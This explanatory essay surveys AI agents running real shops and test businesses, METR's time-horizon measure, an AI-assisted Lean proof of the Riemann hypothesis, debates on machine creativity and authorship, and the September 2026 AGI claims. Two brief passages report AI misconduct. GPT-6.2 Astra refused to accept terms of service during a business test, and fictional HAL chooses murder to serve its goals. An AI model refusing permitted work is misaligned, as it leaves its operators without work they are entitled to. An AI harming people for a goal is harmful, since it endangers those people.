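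Newer models haven't yet done better at starting businesses from nothing. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each invented five online businesses and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and no human could help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, about $2,700 in total, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, mostly because it spent so little, but it sold nothing. Few human founders would be profitable after 77 hours either, so the test mainly shows how these agents begin, not whether they would have recovered.

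### What acting alone requires

Better storage wouldn't have solved Luna's problem with its attendance policy. The policy was saved, and Luna could find it when told to look, but an agent also has to recognize when a saved rule applies. Mona had a more basic problem. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed its duplicate and pointless orders on its limited context window, because once an old order dropped out of the text the model could process, Mona could no longer take it into account. A test of recall after 48 hours would probably catch Mona's failure but miss Luna's, because the tester's question would prompt Luna to look up the policy.

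The agents also make planning mistakes that we might expect a clever agent to avoid. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. It also ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. None of these tasks is hard by itself, but it is hard to keep track of many small commitments due at different times, including ones nobody has mentioned for a week.

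Some mistakes are inevitable, so an agent has to notice and repair them. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It had noticed a real problem, but canned tomatoes are a poor substitute for fresh ones in a sandwich.

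Problems that nobody reports are harder for an AI agent to handle. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, says the firing highlights how much trouble agents have acting without a direct prompt. Part of the reason is that a language model does nothing until software gives it some text, such as an email, a customer's question or a scheduled reminder. A late delivery usually leads to a complaint, but a worker who arrives 20 minutes late may not lead to any message. The operators can set a timer that asks the agent every morning whether anything needs attention, but the agent must still decide to check the attendance records.

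A shopkeeper must also refuse some requests. Messages from owners and customers both reach a language model as text, so it must be trained to recognize whose instructions count for more. Training also tends to make models obliging, which can lose a shop money when customers ask for discounts. The same trait may have affected how Luna treats its staff. Huxiu criticizes Luna for approving leave too readily, but in an IEEE Spectrum passage quoted by Slashdot, a clerk named Felix called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

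An agent needs access to manage a shop's money, and Andon Labs could easily give Luna a card and Claudius control of its prices. But an agent also has running costs that a human owner doesn't. Developers charge for each token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so reading email and reconsidering a decision both cost money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that token costs match or exceed revenue on many days. More checking might prevent some of Mona's bad orders, but it would also raise the token costs.

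An AI agent without a body can hire people to do physical work. This works better than one might expect, but it makes it hard to say who is managing the shop. Felix told IEEE Spectrum, as Slashdot quotes him, that he almost seemed to be running the store himself, alongside an AI with "a checklist". When the AI, Luna, asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Luna would have more control if Felix obeyed every instruction, but the shop would probably run worse.

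The last requirement is legal standing, and Luna relies on that of Andon Labs. The lab signed the lease. It also formally employs every worker, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Luna doesn't need to be a legal person as long as a company is willing to answer for what it does. State laws that deny AI personhood, like Idaho's, don't prevent this arrangement. However, Faisal reports that in the December test GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which must have limited what it could set up.

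### Who chooses the goal

People often call an agent autonomous without saying whether it chooses its final goal, its subgoals or its means. A final goal is what the whole activity is for, such as profit. A subgoal is a stage worth reaching because it serves the final goal, such as having a trained clerk on duty by opening day. The means are the actions that achieve a subgoal, such as posting a job ad and interviewing applicants by phone.

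Luna chooses the means to its goal throughout the day. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna wrote, describes dozens of daily decisions about suppliers, prices, schedules and social media, most of them made without human input. For strategic uncertainties or broken tools, Luna consults what it calls the Board. An AI's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence, but this one matches what the clerks and the lab say. Luna also chose many of its subgoals, such as selling candles and commissioning a mural. The agents in the December test had even more freedom to choose subgoals, and one decided to sell funeral programs with same-day delivery. But Andon Labs chose the final goal in each case, and no agent was free to replace it.

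HAL is closer to Luna in this respect than to the usual idea of a rebel. In Clarke's novel, its makers and Mission Control supply its final goals, and it chooses murder as a means of achieving them. Data, by contrast, resigns from Starfleet because he doesn't accept the purpose Maddox has for him, which is a choice about what his life is for. Samantha also chooses a final goal when she leaves the owner she was installed to help. Colossus and Skynet are harder to classify, because both were built for defense and may be pursuing that aim in a way their makers never intended.

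Current agents don't choose their final goals as Data does, but the goal in their instructions doesn't entirely determine their behavior. Luna, which Andon Labs had asked to make a profit, also showed months of unrequested patience with a worker who was usually late. That patience presumably came from training, and tendencies like this can compete with the assigned goal even though the agent didn't choose them.

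### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to grade agents by how independently they work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the grades by what the user still does. The shop examples below are illustrations.

| The user's role | What the user does | In a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The owner asks for a draft order, edits it and sends it |
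| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | The owner orders the books and the agent orders the candles |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent does the ordering but asks what local customers like |
| Approver | Confirms risky steps and helps when the agent is stuck | The agent runs the shop, but the owner must agree to a dismissal |
| Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency | The owner reads the records and has an off switch |

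Luna doesn't fit in one row because Andon Labs' role varied with the decision. The company was an approver for the dismissal, and arguably more involved than that, since it also raised the matter. For an order of candles, Andon Labs was closer to an observer. A single grade for the whole shop would hide this difference, which matters because dismissing someone does more harm than buying too many candles.

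Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose grades of generality came up earlier, separately rate an agent's autonomy, its efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. An agent that trades imaginary shares all night without supervision has high autonomy but very little efficacy. HAL's control of the doors and air supply counts as efficacy rather than autonomy.

Like Morris and colleagues, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. The model inside Luna, with the same parameters, also answers questions in ordinary chat windows, where a person reads each reply and decides what to do with it. Andon Labs made the model a shop manager by giving it tools, money and a standing instruction, and could make it less autonomous by requiring approval for every order above $200. That rule might have prevented the surplus candles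 without any improvement in the model. The EU's AI Act similarly refers to AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

Permission to work alone doesn't make an AI agent capable of running a shop. Andon Labs can stop supervising attendance, but Luna must then be able to notice who is late. If an agent needs constant prompting, an owner who withdraws may leave the shop with no manager.

### METR's time horizon

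METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Its researchers introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They collected tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on many of the tasks and estimated the times for some others. They then had agents attempt each task several times and recorded how often the agents succeeded.

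Success generally becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance of success.

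Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the office refrigerator, had a 50 percent horizon of a little under an hour in that first study. METR found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent. Both figures are best treated as approximate because Huxiu is a secondary source. Estimates as long as 12 hours are also uncertain because few of the tasks take people that long.

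The figures measure how long the tasks take a person. Huxiu makes the common mistake of describing them as how long the model can work independently. An agent might finish a 12-hour programming task in 40 minutes, or take all night to do something a person could do in a morning. The horizon is also based on tasks with clear instructions and results that can be scored, and a month of shopkeeping can't be scored that way. So a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can safely run a shop for a day.

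The gap between Huxiu's two figures is surprisingly large. Suppose an agent had a constant risk of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that this simple model fitted METR's early results reasonably well. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would then complete a task of t hours with probability (½)^(t/12), just as a radioactive atom with a half-life of 12 hours has that chance of surviving for t hours. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

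t = 12 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours

The reported figure is less than a third of that. The table below extends both calculations, with k set to about 0.6 so that METR's curve passes through Huxiu's two figures.

| Chance of success | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
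| 25% | 24 hours | about 76 hours |

The fitted curve describes an agent that is much less reliable at short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, but more reliable at very long ones. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for an AI. If some tasks depend on reading a diagram, a model with poor vision will fail many of them even when they take a person only ten minutes. The same model may complete a programming task that takes a person a week if it is good at every kind of work involved. Mixing such tasks flattens the curve. Unclear instructions and faulty scoring can also flatten it by making a capable agent fail short tasks, so some of the gap may come from defects in the tests.

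The cause of an agent's failures matters more than the ratio to someone deciding whether to rely on it. The owner would have to check everything if failures were random, but if they are concentrated in certain kinds of task, the owner can learn which kinds and give those to a person, much as Felix does with the electrical cover.

### How errors compound

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps, if the steps are independent and any error ruins the result. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance rises to about 90 percent. A small improvement in reliability that is hard to see in a short demonstration can therefore make a long task worth attempting.

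Correcting errors has the same effect as avoiding them. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 percent of its steps but catches and corrects nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent, so it also finishes about 90 percent of the time. Programming suits agents partly because they can see at once when a test fails and can easily try again. An agent running a shop often can't see that something is wrong until the goods have arrived.

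On the other hand, one error rarely ruins a shop. If Luna makes 30 decisions a day and gets 99 percent of them right, it will make about nine mistakes a month. A business can survive ordering nine surplus boxes of candles, but it is less likely to survive failing to pay the rent.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Luna repeatedly mistook the electrical cover for a coaster, because the same model looking at similar photographs tends to make the same mistake. Repeated errors can be worse than random ones, since asking the agent to check its work may only produce the same answer, but they are also easier to predict. Someone could save a note identifying the object as an electrical cover, which would help as long as Luna consulted it before asking Felix to remove the cover.

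## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: what creativity requires

An AI agent running a shop gets few clear signals that it has made a mistake. In mathematics it can get nearly perfect ones, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

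It concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a simple formula predicts how much rarer, since about one number in ln x is prime near x. Bernhard Riemann found that the errors in this prediction depend on the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part and so corresponds to a point on a plane. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other point except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's center line, where the real part is ½.

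Each zero in the strip adds a wave of error to the prediction, and the waves grow faster for zeros farther to the right. If all the zeros are on the center line, the prediction for the number of primes below x is off by not much more than √x. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the prediction is off by at most a few trillion. Six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that this limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), which in this example is about 10²¹, or 5 percent of the total. Before then, mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip.

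### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. Alpöge says he set the direction but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work began on October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, and ended on November 16.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a related problem, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. He built a function that is zero m times over at every solution, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions. With N solutions, N × m cannot exceed D, so N is at most D/m. A large m therefore gives a tight limit. But the usual way to get repeated zeros relies on derivatives, and whole numbers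 have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

In OpenAI's October papers, Alpöge recognized an argument that amounted to Stepanov's method with m stuck at 1. He thought two of his ideas from a simplified problem might improve on this, and he steered the work toward a setting where both could apply. Claude then supplied much of what was missing. Its most striking suggestion was to chain together theta lifts, which are known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each link would stand in for one more repetition. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand links.

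Alpöge has said that he has little mastery of the area of mathematics that these later steps draw on, which makes his account of Claude's share easier to believe. But he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so a full record of the conversations would be better evidence than his recollection. Anthropic says that someone had earlier simply asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and that Claude failed, although it found a new partial result about the zeta function. That failure is some evidence that asking was not enough and that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though one failed attempt doesn't show that he was indispensable.

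### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called a kernel checks that it does. No person has read the whole proof, and the case for its correctness doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

A Lean proof can be flawless and still prove the wrong thing, for instance if someone has put an unusual definition of "zero" in the files. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, therefore covers four points. The hypothesis is stated correctly, because the statement comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. The files compile without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that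 the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false one, which guards against a flaw in Lean itself.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those results include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), from MIT, also compares the Mathlib files with the official copies and finds them identical byte for byte. Then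 on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and six kernels accepted it.

The theorem is correct, but it is still very hard to say why it is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page second draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

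### Three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. The idea may be new in history or new only to the person who has it, as when a student works out a well-known proof alone. She also distinguished three ways of arriving at creative ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity means finding something nobody had noticed within an accepted style or theory. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style or theory, so people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries.

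The proof is new in history, and its value is obvious. Whether it is surprising is a little harder to judge. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution around 2035 just before the announcement, and as late as July had expected one in the 2040s. But the date surprised those forecasters, whereas Boden meant surprise at the idea itself, for which the √X links are better evidence. Alpöge expected the links to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, though he immediately added that he couldn't see what else the length could have been.

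The combinational part is easy to find, because Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already and Claude helped to join them. OpenAI's result about the 7/8 line is also combinational. According to Leech and colleagues, its paper describes the contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Another example is in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), where the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that one trick has served him unexpectedly well over the years. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative" even though they used his trick.

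A chain with √X links also looks exploratory, since it takes a known operation much further than people had taken it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo in 2016 that Go commentators at first took for a mistake. That comparison also supports calling the proof exploratory, because Move 37 was astonishing but legal, and it didn't change the rules of Go.

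It is much less clear whether the proof transforms anything. Williams quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between distant areas. The first is close to what Boden calls transformation and the second to what she calls combination, and so far there is good evidence only for a new connection. The three standard axioms don't settle whether the proof is transformative, because Évariste Galois kept the axioms of his day and still transformed algebra by studying equations through their symmetries. His work changed the kind of object that mathematicians thought worth studying.

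A readable account of the proof would show whether the argument depends on a new concept or on a very long series of known steps. If there is a new concept, the next test is whether mathematicians start using it on unrelated problems, which could take years. To find out how much of the creativity was Claude's, someone could give the same model everything published up to October 6, without Alpöge's two ideas, and see how far it gets. Another comparison may come from Alessandro Maria Masullo's unfinished draft of more than 900 pages, which was written without AI and takes a different route.

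### Lovelace's objection

The classic argument against machine creativity is older than the Riemann hypothesis. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Taken literally, this is no longer true of computers, because nobody knew how to order one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A better version of the objection is that Claude only drew out what people had put in, since people wrote the papers it learned from, Anthropic's engineers designed the training, and Alpöge chose the direction.

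Alan Turing answered both versions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that nobody can be sure their own original work isn't just the growth of a seed planted by a teacher, or the result of following well-known principles. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him all the time, he replied, and people who make this claim assume that anyone who knows a fact also sees everything that follows from it. The Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms, but it took 167 years to find that out. Turing's first reply is effective against anyone who holds machines to a stricter standard than people. It shows that having had teachers doesn't make a machine unoriginal, though it doesn't show that any given machine is original.

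In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned the objection into a test. They thought that Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, rewarded cheap tricks. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output isn't a fluke or a hardware error, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
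3. Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a program called BRUTUS that wrote short stories about betrayal. BRUTUS failed because its creators could explain every story it wrote.

Language models make the test look much too easy. Anthropic's engineers can't explain in detail why Claude suggested √X links, but they can't explain in detail why it picks a particular rhyme for a bad limerick either, and the test doesn't require the output to be any good. The third condition measures how little people understand a system, which has no necessary connection with originality. A composer is no less creative because she can explain how she wrote a song. If the arithmetic inside the model counted as an explanation, no computer could ever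 pass. The verdict can also change when the output hasn't, since Claude would retroactively fail if researchers traced the √X suggestion through the model next year.

Mark Riedl proposed a more practical version in 2014. A human judge asks for a particular kind of work under given constraints, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy and a talking cat saves the world. The judge then makes the requests harder until the machine fails. The test at least grades the output, but it measures skill at meeting requests, which current models are very good at.

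### Does AI only search?

A more modern objection is that AI tries enormous numbers of possibilities until one works, rather than having ideas. On this view, AI should be best at finding counterexamples. To refute a claim about all whole numbers, a machine only has to find one number for which the claim is false, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

The best evidence on this comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and records when and how each was solved. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of human results from the past decade. If anything, AI relies on counterexamples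 slightly less than people do. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21 percent, although the two counts probably overlap.

Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is, and many of the AI results had substantial human help. Neither limitation would obviously hide a tendency toward counterexamples.

Searching can also produce proofs, but it takes judgment about what is promising. If each line of the short Riemann proof had offered only two plausible continuations, there would have been 2^76,000 possible proofs. No computer could try more than a negligible fraction of them, so a successful search has to discard nearly all the possibilities unexamined. Mathematicians also try approaches and abandon most of them, but OpenAI's typical result seems to have needed fairly little trial and error. Leech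 and colleagues estimate that the average solution used three hours of ordinary computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth, though the 7/8 result presumably took far more.

AI fails at most of the problems people give it. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 percent. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 of computing per problem and no human guidance. The best model solved 3 percent and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also repeat Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't tell how much was skill and how much was picking suitable problems. This is a good reason to be careful with any list of successes, but it applies least to the Riemann hypothesis. As Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a post that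 Mowshowitz quotes, people had named that problem in advance for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Ben Goertzel's remark that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark dates from September, before any of these results. The results don't refute a stronger version of his criticism, that a machine might be superb at answering questions but have no sense of which ones are worth asking. Riemann's great insight was that the primes are related to the zeros of a function, and the question Claude answered arose only because of that insight. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because training can reward correct answers automatically. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with a task such as planning a wedding.

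Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more impressed. He credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. That would answer part of Goertzel's objection, since ideas that people build on are more than faster ways of doing what they could already do. Answering the rest would need different evidence, such as a definition or conjecture that an AI proposed unprompted and mathematicians then chose to work on.

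### Experiments with writers and researchers

A proof assistant such as Lean can't check a short story, so researchers who study creativity outside mathematics mostly ask people to judge works without knowing who or what produced them.

In a study presented at a 2025 conference, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had 49 specialists in language technology each write an idea for a research project, and had a language model generate others on the same topics. A group of 79 specialists, some of whom had also written ideas, rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours, and new reviewers scored the finished projects. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including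 novelty, so much of the AI's advantage had evidently come from how good its ideas sounded. On several measures, the human ideas came out ahead.

The first study also found that the model repeated itself. Out of 4,000 ideas that it generated, only about 200 were distinct.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared models with trained writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Both wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers chose between them without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (1 would mean no preference). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, with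 odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. In Boden's terms, the further-trained model did excellent exploratory work in a style that somebody else created.

*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyzed five earlier experiments, in which some people brainstormed with ChatGPT and others without it, to see how AI affects the ideas of a group as a whole. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94 percent of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The people without ChatGPT all had different ideas. An individual user would not have noticed the overlap, because each idea looked original on its own.

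All these studies used models that are now out of date, so the quality scores probably understate what AI can do. The loss of variety may last longer, because it comes partly from many people consulting the same model, and a better model doesn't change that.

### Who counts as the author or inventor?

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that the institute hasn't decided who should receive the money.

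Courts have considered such questions for longer, largely because of Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who has spent years seeking recognition for his machines. In 2018 he applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming a system called the Creativity Machine as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges observed that the act refers to an author's lifespan, heirs, nationality and signature, none of which a machine has. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

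Thaler also sought patents for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming an AI called DABUS as the inventor. An American appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, in 2023, and Britain's Supreme Court reached the same result later that year. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves one.

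As with the state laws on personhood, the courts' rulings did not depend on what the machine could do, and they don't stop people from using AI. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that someone who only types prompts generally isn't the author of the result, but that a person can own what they add, select or arrange. The US Patent and Trademark Office said in November 2025 that AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and that the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite idea of the complete invention.

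That standard would be awkward for a collaboration like Alpöge's, although it doesn't matter in his case because nobody can patent a theorem. Suppose a chemist steered an AI toward a promising family of molecules, and the AI went on to design a drug that she didn't yet understand. She could not name the AI as the inventor, and she might struggle to show that she had conceived the drug herself. If she couldn't show that, nobody could patent it.

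## The claim of September 2026 that AGI has arrived

OpenAI launched the model GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks before Levent Alpöge released his proof. Within four days of the launch, two of the industry's best-known executives had welcomed the arrival of AGI, one cautiously and the other without qualification.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", perhaps to Astra itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the word no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in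 a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it, or the next one.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on September 6, "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had trained it on. He also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI. Huang does have one, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make his claim false.

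The more serious problem, which the AGI Society pointed out a week after the launch, is that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both had been more specific earlier. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, using the test of whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this test, and quotes an analyst who calls such a company "a hypothetical" until someone builds one. In April, Brockman predicted AGI "within the next couple years". According to StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he expected it to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That standard is rough, but there are scores to compare with it.

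### What Astra's scores measure

The table combines results from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with ARC Prize's own result for the standard version of its test. The last column gives the best score OpenAI listed for any other model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
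| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a desktop computer | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office procedures | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% | 30.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for the research group Epoch AI, and those in the hardest tier can take a specialist days or weeks to solve. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, so that software can check it. Most of the scores in OpenAI's announcement are consistent with a set of 41 problems, which would mean that Astra missed one. The test doesn't require proofs, but Astra has also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous limit was 240.

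In OSWorld, a model looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Astra's score of 72.6 percent includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks Astra completed. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for OpenAI's previous model.

AutomationBench is closer to ordinary office work, where a procedure may run through several programs and depend on company rules. Astra scored 41.4 percent, more than twice as much as OpenAI's previous model. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), Wu (2026) concludes from this spread of results that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails in long procedures with vague goals. That agrees with what happened at Luna's shop. OpenAI's announcement gives no human scores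 for AutomationBench, and an office worker who had never seen the company's systems might also score poorly. Astra's score therefore shows that it is unreliable at this work, but not that it is worse than people.

Astra's higher scores also didn't always put it ahead of other models. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, by almost eight points, and on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Neither executive had described Fable 5.1 as AGI.

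### Two scores for the same games

Most of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in the benchmark series that François Chollet started. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game responds and plan moves. ARC Prize, the organization behind the series, tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. The test measures how efficiently a player learns as well as whether it wins, so a model that finishes a level by trying everything scores poorly.

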